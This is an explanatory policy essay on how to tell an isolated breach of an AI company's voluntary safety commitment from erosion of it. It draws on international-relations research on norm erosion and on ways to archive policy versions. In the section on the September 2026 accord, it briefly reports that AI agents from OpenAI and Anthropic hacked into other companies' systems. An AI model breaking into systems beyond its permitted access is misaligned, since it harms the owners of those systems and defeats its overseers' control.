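# Telling a weakening AI safety commitment apart from an isolated breach

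## What AI companies have promised and how a promise can fail

Voluntary safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will test their most capable models for danger, what they will disclose about the results, and when they will hold a model back. Leading developers have made several rounds of them since 2023, some jointly at the invitation of governments and some alone. No regulator enforces most of them, although California now requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. Their force depends mainly on whether companies keep them and whether anyone objects when they do not.

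Suppose a company has promised to publish a safety report with each major model, describing the model's capabilities and limits. It releases a new model without a report, and three weeks later there is still none. The safety team may have run late, with everyone in the company regarding the report as overdue, or the managers may no longer think they owe anybody a report. These two situations call for different responses, but they look the same from outside on the day of release. A journalist, an official or an employee who notices the missing report has to work out which one it is.

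### The promises, 2023 to 2026

The first joint round came on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it could do, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as priorities. They also agreed to protect their model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), share safety findings with one another and publish more about what their models can and cannot do. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the text didn't explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether senior managers had to see those results first. A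 company could therefore release a model despite alarming results without breaking its commitment.

The next round of promises, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), addressed this point. The same seven companies and nine others, including xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company was to name thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable without further protection, and say what it would do if a model reached one. If no protection could bring the risk back under the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. The companies also promised to report publicly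 on their models' capabilities and limitations, which is the kind of promise at issue in the case of the missing report.

The Seoul text also lets companies withhold details of how they carry out these steps if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. So if a company publishes few details about its safety work, that does not by itself prove a breach.

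Some companies had frameworks before Seoul, the first in September 2023, and more followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with frameworks as of December 2025. All twelve frameworks included safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories are on the list. The other six (IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute) were missing from it about ten months after the date by which they had promised a framework.

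Most frameworks have an "if-then" form: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will do a certain thing before going further. For example, under the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quoted, if a model can give meaningful help to a person with only basic technical training in making a known biological weapon, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. In practice, staff test the model before release and compare the result with the threshold. If the model is over the threshold, they add protections, and OpenAI releases the model only once they judge these good enough. A higher threshold covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. For these, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

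A pause commitment is an if-then promise that a company will stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. Some companies have since weakened their commitments. An if-then promise can fail if the company skips the test, moves the threshold, or accepts weak safeguards as sufficient. Words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" also leave much to the judgment of the people who want to ship the model.

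The most recent joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It came after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) recounts. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control and audit:

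1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
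4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and sees to it that the company deals with the problems.

None of the four layers is a promise to withhold a model. The accord concerns who does the checking, whereas the Seoul commitments also covered what a company must do when a check finds something intolerable. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that the one-page text contained no penalties and no timeline. Trump nevertheless called it morally binding. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies. This complicates any later attempt to measure the accord's influence, because a company that goes on doing what it did before will look fully compliant.

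The six companies' pledges were given deadlines on 3 December 2026, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House wording, reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, only says that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that day to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 30 December, even if the auditor delivered nothing for two years.

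Still, the accord is better than it was in September, because the December deadlines make a breach much easier to detect. A promise to be "responsible" is too vague for anyone to show that a company has broken it, but anyone can ask on 1 January whether the company has hired an auditor.

### Breach, revision and erosion

A commitment is a company's published promise to do or refrain from something, whether or not other companies make the same promise. A breach is a failure to keep a commitment. It is isolated if the company and its observers treat it as a failure, it does not recur, and the commitment remains in force. If the missing report were an isolated breach, the company would admit that the report was late, publish it, and deliver the next one on time. Nobody can establish on the day of a breach that it is isolated, because that depends on what the company does with its next model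 and the one after, so any early judgment is partly a forecast.

Some departures from an old promise are legitimate. The science of testing AI models is young, and a company that could never change its framework would soon be using outdated tests and thresholds. The signatories at Seoul allowed for this by agreeing that their approaches "may evolve" and that they are to disclose any changes publicly and give reasons. A legitimate revision has to meet at least that requirement. But nothing in the clause limits the direction of the change, so a company could raise a danger threshold so high that no model would reach it, publish a short explanation, and still satisfy the clause. To be legitimate, a revision must also serve the purpose of the old version at least about as well, given what the company has learned since. People will disagree about whether a particular revision does this, which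 is one reason the cases are hard.

Erosion is a lasting loss of a commitment's hold, in which departures from it spread and people stop describing them as departures. The change in how people describe them matters more than the spread. A company might miss three reports in a row, apologising and setting a new deadline each time. That is a poor record and may be the beginning of erosion, but the company is still measuring itself against the promise. If its spokesman instead says after the third missed report that such reports come out when they are useful, the promise has lost its hold, even if its wording hasn't changed.

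Breaking a promise and weakening it can each happen without the other. A company that fails to publish a promised report, admits it and repairs the failure has broken its commitment but left it about as strong as before. Suppose the company instead changes "we will publish a report at release" to "we aim to publish a report within a reasonable period". Every later delay then complies with the policy, so an observer who counted only violations would see the company's record improve even though its promise had become nearly worthless.

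Pause commitments are especially easy to weaken without breaking them. A company that promises not to deploy a model above some threshold cannot break that promise until it has such a model. Before then, it can move the threshold, narrow the list of dangers or drop the clause, and then release the model without violating its own policy.

Google has withdrawn a promise about weapons, a field close to AI safety. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, it announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In early 2025 it removed the commitment, citing competition and the geopolitical situation. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford gives this as an example of backtracking and adds that a 2021 cloud contract with Israel had already suggested a shift towards national security work. But he also allows that the change may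 have been merited, in which case it would show the useful flexibility of voluntary promises. The removal alone is consistent with both readings. Choosing between them would require looking at Google's conduct before the change, the reasons it gave and what other companies then did.

### One company's promise and the shared expectation

The last item, what other companies do, concerns norms rather than commitments. A norm is a shared expectation within a group of actors about how its members ought to behave. "Our company will publish a safety report" is a commitment, while "Companies that build frontier models ought to publish safety reports" is a norm. People often confuse the two, especially when they read joint documents. A text with sixteen signatures is strictly sixteen commitments with the same wording, though it looks like a norm. Whether there is also a norm depends on what the signatories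 expect of each other and of companies that never signed.

There is some evidence that such an expectation exists. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that these closely resembled the Seoul commitments, in places word for word. Both groups promised red-teaming and openness about what their models can do. But the Seoul commitments center on thresholds that companies should not cross, while the Chinese commitments focus on data security, infrastructure and open-source releases. Similarly, all twelve company frameworks in METR's survey have safeguards for deployment, but only eight have conditions for halting development. Developers seem to be more widely expected to test their models and disclose what they can do than to ever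 stop development.

Companies also cite the joint promises when it suits them. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* listed the White House voluntary commitments, presumably those of 2023, among the existing building blocks of a national safety system, and said that frontier developers had already adopted them. This is a sign that the promises still counted for something three years on, but a modest one, because OpenAI had good reason to describe the industry as well behaved. It was arguing for a particular federal law at the time, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the blueprint appeared in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

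A company's commitment and the norm across the industry can weaken separately. Suppose one of the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment deletes them. If the other eight keep theirs, and they and outside critics treat the deletion as a fault, the norm may still be reasonably strong. Suppose instead that seven of the nine delete their conditions over a year and hardly anyone remarks on it. The other two still have their commitments, but the norm has collapsed. Those two are also in a harder position than before, because a company that keeps a burdensome promise when its competitors don't loses market share. Wildeford describes the competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone were careful, but each gains by cutting corners while the others are careful.

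The September 2026 accord shows why the levels need separate treatment. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the earlier commitments in 2023 and at Seoul. Their leaders attended the White House lunch where the accord was agreed, but Stan reported that neither company signed it. This matters for tracking the shared expectation, because two large developers have not joined the newest joint promise. It is not evidence that either company has weakened its own commitments, because both had published frameworks and declining to sign the accord does not change them.

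### Why the diagnosis matters

After a lapse, the company should publish the missing report, explain what went wrong and make someone responsible for the next one. Critics can help by citing the promise, because the company still accepts it and the dispute is only about performance. Citing the promise won't work after erosion, because the company regards it as out of date and no longer thinks it owes a report. The remaining options are to obtain a new promise, preferably with dates and a named person responsible for it, or to replace the promise with a law.

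Which of these makes sense depends partly on the level. If one company has drifted while its competitors have kept their commitments, pressure from customers, staff and rivals may be enough to get it to make a new one. If the shared expectation has gone, a new promise from any single company will face the same competitive pressure that weakened the old one, and the case for legislation is much stronger. Losing that expectation may also affect court rulings. Wildeford points out that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. A common safety practice can therefore become a legal benchmark even without a statute, and if companies abandon the practice together, the benchmark is likely to fall too.

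Mistakes in either direction can do harm. An official who takes one late report for the end of the promise may push for a law when a reminder would have been enough, and Wildeford argues that good rules in this field are hard to write in advance. An official can also make the opposite mistake and keep waiting after the promise has weakened. Wildeford describes a usual path from company policies to joint commitments, then to industry practice and finally to regulation, and the signatories of the September accord left room for later laws. Views differ on how much remains to be done. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. If the voluntary promises are meant to hold until a law is passed, legislators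 need to know whether they still hold, and a list of missed deadlines is not enough to tell them.

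## How international relations scholars tell a violated norm from a dying one

Researchers in international relations, the part of political science that studies how states deal with one another, have argued for nearly two decades about when a rule that states keep breaking is still a rule. Most of the rules they study have no world government to enforce them, so these researchers are in roughly the same position as the journalist with the missing safety report. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) gave probably the most usable answer in *Things We Lost in the Fire*. They looked at what people argue about after a violation, as well as at how many violations there are.

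### Disputes about application and disputes about validity

Two earlier schools disagreed about whether open argument weakens a norm. The first held that norms develop in sequence, as campaigners promote them, states adopt them, and eventually everyone takes them for granted. In that view, any open argument about an established norm is a step backwards. The other school, associated with the political scientist Antje Wiener, regarded argument as normal and even necessary, because people in different countries have to work out what a norm means for them. But its members never said how much argument would weaken a norm.

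Deitelhoff and Zimmermann point out that a norm concerns what actors ought to do, so it can survive violations. It holds mainly because the actors it binds accept the obligation, and only secondarily because anyone enforces it. A state that violates a norm will usually offer a justification, and by doing so it concedes that it had an obligation. In their example, American torture of terrorism suspects might even have strengthened the ban on torture if the United States had defended it as a valid exemption or other states had condemned it. But if violations are constant, the other parties stop trusting that anyone shares the obligation, and the norm weakens whatever people say about it.

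The next step is to separate two kinds of dispute. An application dispute is about whether a norm covers a given case or what it requires there, as when a company says that its new model is only a minor update and so needs no safety report. These disputes are routine because nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case, and settling one usually makes the rule clearer. A validity dispute is about whether the norm should bind anyone at all, as when a company says that developers shouldn't have to publish safety reports.

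Disputes about a norm's application can be hard to tell from disputes about its validity. In *Contestation from within*, Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024) treat a government's denial that a practice amounts to torture as an application dispute. They treat a claim to a wartime exception as a validity dispute, because the core of the torture ban is that it has no exceptions. If a norm did allow exceptions for emergencies, the same claim would be an application dispute. An analyst therefore has to write down a norm's core claim before classifying arguments about it.

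On this account, disputes endanger a norm when they shift from how it applies to whether it is valid, and also when they become permanent. A permanent dispute over what a norm requires endangers it even if nobody attacks the norm itself, because nobody can recognise a violation and critics have nothing definite to accuse anyone of.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann derive a two-part test from this, which underlies the definition of erosion given earlier. A norm is stable as long as compliance is fairly high and the actors it binds still describe non-compliance as non-compliance. It is eroding when neither is true any longer. They set no figure for "fairly high" because the level of compliance that is realistic varies from norm to norm.

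They also expect more disputes about how to apply a norm when it is vague rather than precise, and when it requires an action rather than forbids one. The same applies to AI companies' commitments. A promise to test models and report the results will lead to many arguments about which tests to run and how much detail to report, most of them harmless. A promise not to deploy a model above a stated threshold should lead to fewer, so frequent arguments about it deserve more attention.

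### The responsibility to protect and the whaling ban

The responsibility to protect is the doctrine that a state must shield its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If it massively fails to do so, other states must act through the UN Security Council. World leaders adopted the doctrine by consensus at a UN summit in 2005, but within months several governments were backing away from it. The Council invoked it over Darfur in 2006, then left it out of later resolutions on the conflict. In 2008 Gareth Evans, one of the doctrine's leading advocates, asked whether its time had come and gone. The Council used it to justify intervention in Libya in 2011 but could not agree on anything similar for Syria.

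Deitelhoff and Zimmermann thought the alarm was premature. Governments were arguing about whether a particular crisis qualified and how intrusive an intervention could be, but hardly any denied that a state owes its people protection. Some of these arguments made the doctrine more precise. When the military junta in Myanmar refused foreign help after a cyclone in 2008, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to apply the doctrine. Other governments rejected this, which clarified that the doctrine does not cover natural disasters unless the government is itself responsible for massive harm. In 2009 a large majority of the UN General Assembly chose to work on putting the text into practice rather than renegotiate it.

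Events since 2013 fit this reading only in part. In May 2021 the General Assembly voted by 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to put the doctrine on its annual agenda, so open opponents are still few. But Russia continued to veto Security Council resolutions on Syria, and since 2011 the Council has not authorised force against a sitting government to protect its people. Most governments still accept the doctrine but seldom act on its most demanding part, so the two halves of the test lead to different conclusions. Calling the norm healthy means giving more weight to what governments say than to what they do.

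The whaling ban had the opposite outcome. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, with exemptions for aboriginal subsistence and scientific research. By the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped. The early disputes were about the exemptions and did not threaten the ban itself. The Makah, a Native American people on the Pacific coast, applied to resume hunting. They had stopped 70 years earlier because industrial whalers had emptied their waters of whales. Critics accused Japan of abusing the research exemption, and Japan worked hard to show that its hunt was legal.

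During the 1990s the opponents began to challenge the ban itself. Its supporters had presented it as a temporary measure while scientists established how many whales were left. Several populations, including some of minke whales, turned out not to be endangered, but the anti-whaling states blocked or delayed proposals to relax the rules. Whaling countries replied that any nation may use its natural resources sustainably. Caribbean and African governments with little interest in whaling took their side, partly because they resented former colonial powers and Western environmentalists deciding what the rest of the world could eat. In 2006 the pro-whaling states passed a resolution against the ban, but they lacked the three-quarters majority needed to lift it.

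Deitelhoff and Zimmermann give two reasons for the change. First, threats of American sanctions and direct action against whaling ships produced a backlash that turned a minor economic interest into a matter of principle. Second, no body could settle what the ban required, and the supermajority rule prevented either side from changing it. Even so, whaling did not surge. Norway and Iceland together caught 516 minke whales in 2012 under their formal objections to the moratorium. Acceptance of the norm had fallen well before conduct changed much, so an observer who looked only at catches would have missed the decline.

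The case also shows how a dispute over whether a norm applies can become a dispute over whether it is valid. A government that says "the ban was for a period of uncertainty, and the uncertainty is over" is applying the ban's own terms. It disputes the ban's validity only when it also says that nobody had the right to impose such a ban. Disputes over company safety frameworks could shift in the same way, because those frameworks are justified by the immaturity of the science.

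In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled, by twelve votes to four, that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research. Until then, the ban had lacked an authoritative ruling on how it applied. Japan started a new research programme the following year. In 2018 it asked the commission to allow some commercial whaling again, lost by 41 votes to 27, and announced that it would leave. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019 and ended its Antarctic hunt. The departure supports the forecast that a validity dispute would damage the norm. It also suggests that a ruling on application comes too late once a party has rejected the rule. Still, Japan had to leave the commission to hunt whales commercially in the open, most members have kept the moratorium, and countries have not generally returned to whaling.

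### Six disputes compared

Two cases chosen to illustrate an argument cannot test it. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), by Zimmermann, Deitelhoff, Max Lesch, Antonio Arcudi and Anton Peez, extended the comparison to six. Four are contemporary: the ban on torture, the responsibility to protect, the whaling moratorium and the duty to prosecute the gravest international crimes. Two are historical: the transatlantic slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to seize enemy vessels. The wider comparison supported the main argument that norms tend to weaken when challengers dispute the validity of their core claims, and to remain robust when challengers dispute only their application and the dispute does not become permanent.

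The paper found different causes in the two periods. In the contemporary cases, whether challengers moved on to disputing a norm's validity, and whether the norm weakened, depended on how fair they thought the procedures of international institutions were. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered.

Lesch and colleagues show how perceived unfairness affected the duty to prosecute, which the International Criminal Court enforces when states are unable or unwilling to do so. In 2008 the court's prosecutor requested an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. The African Union asked the Security Council to suspend the case to protect peace efforts in Darfur, as the court's statute allows. The Council merely took note of the request. It also refused to postpone a separate investigation in Kenya, and an attempt to give the General Assembly the power to suspend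 cases failed. African governments then changed their arguments. Ethiopia's government called the court a political instrument aimed at Africans. The African Union told its members not to cooperate over the warrant, and al-Bashir made more than 75 foreign trips after his indictment. African states rarely criticised host countries for failing to arrest him.

This case meets both parts of the erosion test, but it didn't end in collapse. In 2016 the African Union called on its members to leave the International Criminal Court, and by 2024 only Burundi had left.

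The United States challenged the ban on torture after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but by 2008 its challenge had virtually disappeared. In 2006 American officials appeared before the Committee against Torture, a panel of experts that reviews every party to the torture convention by the same procedure. The committee rejected their arguments. The officials complained that it was exceeding its authority but continued to take part. Lesch and colleagues attribute the decline of the challenge partly to this equal treatment of all parties. They acknowledge other causes, including criticism from allies and growing doubts inside the American government about whether its interrogation methods worked, and they say that their argument needs further testing. Two cases are too few to conclude that fair procedures will generally stop a powerful challenger.

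### Four indicators of robustness

Scholars measure a norm by its robustness, meaning how firmly it holds. Robustness has two sides. Validity is whether people accept the norm, and facticity is whether it guides what they do. A norm can be widely accepted and still widely broken. Every state prohibits slavery, yet estimates put the number of enslaved people above 40 million. The encyclopedia entry *Norms* (Dal Mastio and Panizza, 2026) lists the four indicators that researchers now use to cover both sides: acceptance in treaties and discourse (called concordance), third-party reactions to violations, compliance, and implementation, which means building the norm into institutions.

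Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban?*, used them to find out whether American conduct had damaged the ban worldwide. Lawyers in the Bush administration had written memos defining torture narrowly enough to permit the interrogation methods the government wanted, and had claimed that the president could override the prohibition. The CIA held at least 119 people in a secret programme, with active help from some forty governments. In public, American officials insisted that their country did not torture. Schmidt and Sikkink call this "covert validity contestation" because the lawyers presented their arguments as interpretation while in effect justifying exceptions to a rule that allows none.

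They found little damage to the norm's acceptance. No state withdrew from any of the three anti-torture treaties. More than forty other countries ratified the UN convention after 2000, though ten of them refused to recognise the powers of the committee that monitors it. Other governments also became more vigilant. Such opt-outs had drawn few objections before 2000, but afterwards 26 countries formally objected to reservations that seemed to undermine the treaty.

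For third-party reactions, they searched 251,287 leaked American diplomatic cables, which record what officials said in private. The closest allies of the United States rejected its position, at first separately and without much effect, later in a more coordinated way. Some did so to their own disadvantage. Worries about what would happen to prisoners delayed a Dutch troop deployment to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years, and Finland delayed ratifying an extradition treaty. According to an account by the University of Southern Denmark, several states also closed the secret prisons on their soil after the press exposed them, and the CIA struggled to find replacements. Other governments took advantage of the precedent, including Sudan's, which used the American idea of "illegal combatants" to justify its own actions. But no government praised torture or declared the ban dead.

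The evidence on compliance was mixed. The average level of torture across 202 countries, scored from 0 to 2, was roughly flat after 2000. It had risen mostly in the 1980s, when nobody was disputing the ban. Schmidt and Sikkink then compared the forty countries that had actively helped the CIA with the rest. The two groups did not differ significantly before 2001, but afterwards the helpers' record worsened relative to the others'. This difference was not visible in the global average, and the comparison can't prove that helping the CIA caused it.

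Domestic implementation helps explain which states resisted. States with strong legal enforcement tended to confront the United States, in part because their officials feared being implicated under their own laws. Among the states that helped it, those without strong domestic legal structures were the most affected. A single verdict on "the norm" would also have hidden that the ban became stronger in some countries and weaker in others.

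Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, also ask how varied a norm's supporters are, a question that applies to all four indicators. They count support as varied when it comes from states with different cultures and interests, from international organisations, from non-state actors, and from institutions at several levels. Part of their reasoning comes from finance. Just as an investor who holds many similar assets can lose everything in one shock, a norm whose supporters all have the same interests can lose them all at once. Varied support also makes a norm harder to dismiss as one group's preference, and makes enforcement more credible because someone is likely to be both willing and able to act.

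They tried this on international criminal law, looking at ordinary publics and rebel groups as well as governments. Foreign ministries' opinions alone would have been too narrow a sample, since the norm binds rebel commanders as well as presidents. The core idea that individuals should answer for atrocities had robust support, but how to apply it in practice was still disputed, and they saw hints that the dispute was growing.

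### Open and hidden challenges

The American memos show that a party that wants to escape a norm may prefer not to say so, and any method that relies on open argument can miss this kind of challenge. Researchers therefore sort challenges by whether they are open or hidden and whether they consist of words or behaviour. The table applies the four combinations to a company that has promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and publish the results.

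| | Open | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Verbal** | Executives say that developers should no longer have to publish test results. | Executives praise the promise in terms that lower what it requires. |
| **Behavioural** | The company releases a model without publishing any results. | The company runs the tests in a form too weak to reveal a dangerous ability. |

These types overlap, and a single campaign can use several of them. The United States, for example, denied torturing anyone while it ran secret prisons and circulated legal opinions to protect its interrogators. Distinguishing them is most useful when everyone endorses a norm but conduct still falls short of it, as with slavery, because an observer who looks only for open disagreement will conclude that the norm is strong.

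Hidden challenges are also the easiest kind to imagine where none exist. Anyone can see plain non-compliance, but an analyst has to interpret an endorsement to call it a disguised attack, and a suspicious analyst can read almost any statement that way. A failure to carry out a norm may also have more ordinary causes, such as lack of money or an ambiguous rule. In the torture case, researchers could rely on the memos and a Senate investigation, but few companies will face disclosure on that scale.

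### Whether norms die

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn emphasize conduct, rather than the kind of argument, in explaining a norm's fate. In a 2012 article that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann discuss, Panke and Petersohn argued that erosion begins when violations go unpunished. Others see this and follow, until the new practice no longer counts as non-compliance. Their examples included the norm against using mercenaries. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann replied that whaling shows the reverse order, with acceptance of the norm declining and no cascade of violations.

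Panke and Petersohn's later paper, *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. They compared six cases and found that challengers tend to negotiate when a norm belongs to an international regime or organisation, and stop complying when it doesn't. The whaling states, for example, recruited allies and argued because whaling had a commission where they could win votes. If the challengers are stronger than the defenders, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and whether its environment is changing. A precise norm in a changing environment dies because nobody can reinterpret it to fit the new conditions, while a vague norm in a stable environment survives with a narrower scope.

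Scholars divided along similar lines over the torture ban. *Norm regress* (McKeown, 2007) argued that senior officials had made torture normal within the United States, and that the ban faced a crisis of legitimacy there even though acceptance remained high worldwide. McKeown expected further torture by liberal states to spread the crisis to the international norm. Christopher Kutz judged that the American norm was probably dead, and *How Norms Die* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014), a reply to Kutz, identifies opinion polls as the best evidence for that judgment. Schmidt and Sikkink likewise found weakened support among Americans, but no general decline abroad. These findings are compatible if each author specifies whose norm is under discussion.

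Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, argue against describing norms as dying. They re-examined four norms that scholars had thought dead: those against mercenaries, torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the one requiring a declaration of war. They concluded that none had disappeared, but that states had modified or replaced them or they had become obsolete. Percy and Sandholtz give two reasons for the mistake. Scholars study a norm in isolation, although other norms and institutions support it, and they treat compliance as the main measure of its strength, although compliance fluctuates and a norm can survive many violations. Norms that seem to be declining sometimes return decades later.

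Percy and Sandholtz's warning about compliance is sound, and the whaling and torture cases support it. But erosion is more useful to look for than death, which they define as ceasing to exist in any form. A promise can lose nearly all its practical value long before that, and a rewording that leaves it unable to stop anything would still count as modification in their terms. A norm's possible revival in 2050 is also little help to an official who has to decide this year whether to ask for a law.

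According to Lesch and Zimmermann's *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), scholars assess the robustness of norms in widely different ways and have often reached competing conclusions as a result. A claim that a norm is eroding should therefore specify which indicator has changed, and for which actors.

### From states to companies

All this research concerns norms among states, many of them written into treaties. There are few AI developers, and they write their own rules, can revise them alone, and compete for customers. Each of these differences affects the indicators.

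The simplest problem is the small number of companies. An average over the dozen with published frameworks is much less informative than one over 202 countries, and one departure by a leading developer may matter more than five by minor ones. Acceptance and compliance are therefore better recorded company by company. Simmons and Jo also say that their approach is meant particularly for norms that apply to more than one concentrated set of creators and addressees. The frontier developers are close to being a single such set, since the same few firms write the promises and have to keep them. One shock could also end their support, such as a rival's breakthrough that puts all of them under pressure to release sooner. Support from insurers, large customers, governments and employees would therefore be better evidence of breadth than twelve signatures from companies in the same position.

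The original method loses the most reliability when a party can revise its commitment unilaterally. Opponents of the whaling ban needed three-quarters of the votes to change it, so they had to attack it in public for years, and Japan eventually had to leave the International Whaling Commission. A company that no longer wants a pause commitment can publish a new version of its policy the same day. It never needs to dispute the commitment's validity publicly, so the absence of such a dispute is much less reassuring than it would be among states. The second half of the erosion test also becomes unreliable, since conduct that broke the old text may comply with the new one. The remedy is to compare conduct with both the earlier and current versions, and to examine any change in what the commitment covers or requires as separate evidence.

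AI developers have no standing forum for negotiating their safety promises, so a discontented company is more likely to stop complying or rewrite its policy than to campaign for a change. The field also changes fast. If Panke and Petersohn's findings carry over to AI, precise promises are the most likely to disappear outright, while vague ones survive by coming to mean less. This complicates the argument for making promises precise so that breaches are easy to prove.

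There is also nobody with the standing to declare that a company has broken a commitment. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch 2023) shows that violations of the ban on torture and ill-treatment left the norm more developed because institutions had labelled them violations. In the 1960s and 1970s, European human rights bodies found that Greece and the United Kingdom had violated the ban, and the definition they worked out shaped the UN convention of 1984. The Committee against Torture later ruled against Israel and the United States, and in 2008 it issued a general statement confirming that the ban has no exceptions. The nearest equivalent in AI is the external auditors that six companies have agreed to hire. But each company will choose its own auditor, and auditors who check internal controls do not necessarily rule on whether a promise has been broken.

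The lack of a forum may also change why disputes escalate. Zimmermann and colleagues traced the contemporary shifts to perceived unfairness in international institutions, but AI companies have few such institutions to resent. Their finding that challengers' relative power mattered in the historical cases may be a better guide. If so, the first question about a company that abandons a promise is how powerful it is within the industry.

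Third-party reactions are also useful evidence about AI safety commitments, but commercial rivalry makes them harder to interpret. When the Dutch objected to American detention policy, they had little to gain and delayed their own deployment. A developer that criticises a competitor over a missing safety report may be defending the norm or advertising its own product. If it stays silent, that is ambiguous too, because it may want the same freedom for itself. Reactions that require the critic to give something up, such as a customer cancelling a contract, deserve the most weight.

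Compliance is still worth recording for promises that fall due regularly, like reports at release, but it shows almost nothing about a pause commitment that no model has yet triggered. Competition also makes each company's compliance depend on the others'. Dal Mastio and Panizza describe actors as following a norm when they expect others to follow it and to approve of their doing so, so a mistaken belief that rivals are cheating can do as much harm as actual cheating. They also cite the norm against plastic microbeads, which did spread among companies. Activists and scientists pushed for it, and many manufacturers phased the beads out voluntarily, but that change was cheap, while holding back a leading AI model is expensive.

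Implementation probably transfers best. A company that keeps a testing team with the authority to delay a release makes its promise harder to drop, much as strong domestic courts made it harder to draw some governments into torture. Outsiders can check some of this, such as whether the policy names a responsible officer or whether the team still exists, but they usually cannot see whether that officer has ever stopped anything.

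## Keeping a record of promises over time

Erosion is a change in a commitment, so nobody can find it by reading a single document. Suppose two companies' policies both promise a safety report within 90 days of a model's release. Two years ago, one promised the report on release day and the other promised nothing. The first company has weakened a commitment, while the second has made a new one. An observer can only tell these cases apart by reading the older policies, which companies don't always leave online.

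### What a usable record contains

Anyone tracking a commitment needs every version of the policy, with its date. Version numbers are not enough, because companies sometimes replace a file without changing the number. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) set out to collect every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, and found nine files that a company had replaced at the same web address or under the same label. Most of the replacements fixed trivial things, such as a misspelled surname. But by late March 2025 Meta had deleted a few words from its framework, still labelled version 1.1, so that it no longer covered models that matched the most capable ones in existence, only those that exceeded them.

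The record also needs a stored copy of each file, kept so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Zhu uses a hash for this, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one comma produces a different string, so anyone who downloads the policy later can check whether it is the same document. The record-keeper has to publish the hash at the time or give it to someone else, because otherwise a person who alters the stored copy can compute a new hash to match. Outside archives also help. Zhu took fourteen files from the Internet Archive, but could not retrieve three known versions at all.

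Saving copies frequently would catch most replacements. Open Terms Archive, a project that monitors the terms of online services, has checked the policies of generative AI providers twice a day since November 2025. It follows 56 documents from twelve services. The project focuses on how providers regulate the use of their products, but the same method would presumably work for safety frameworks.

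The record should include each version and the company's own account of what it changed, such as a changelog, an announcement, or a redline (a copy that marks every insertion and deletion). The account is evidence of what the company was willing to acknowledge. It can't replace the texts, because about two-thirds of material changes were silent by Zhu's strict standard, so someone who read only the account would have missed them.

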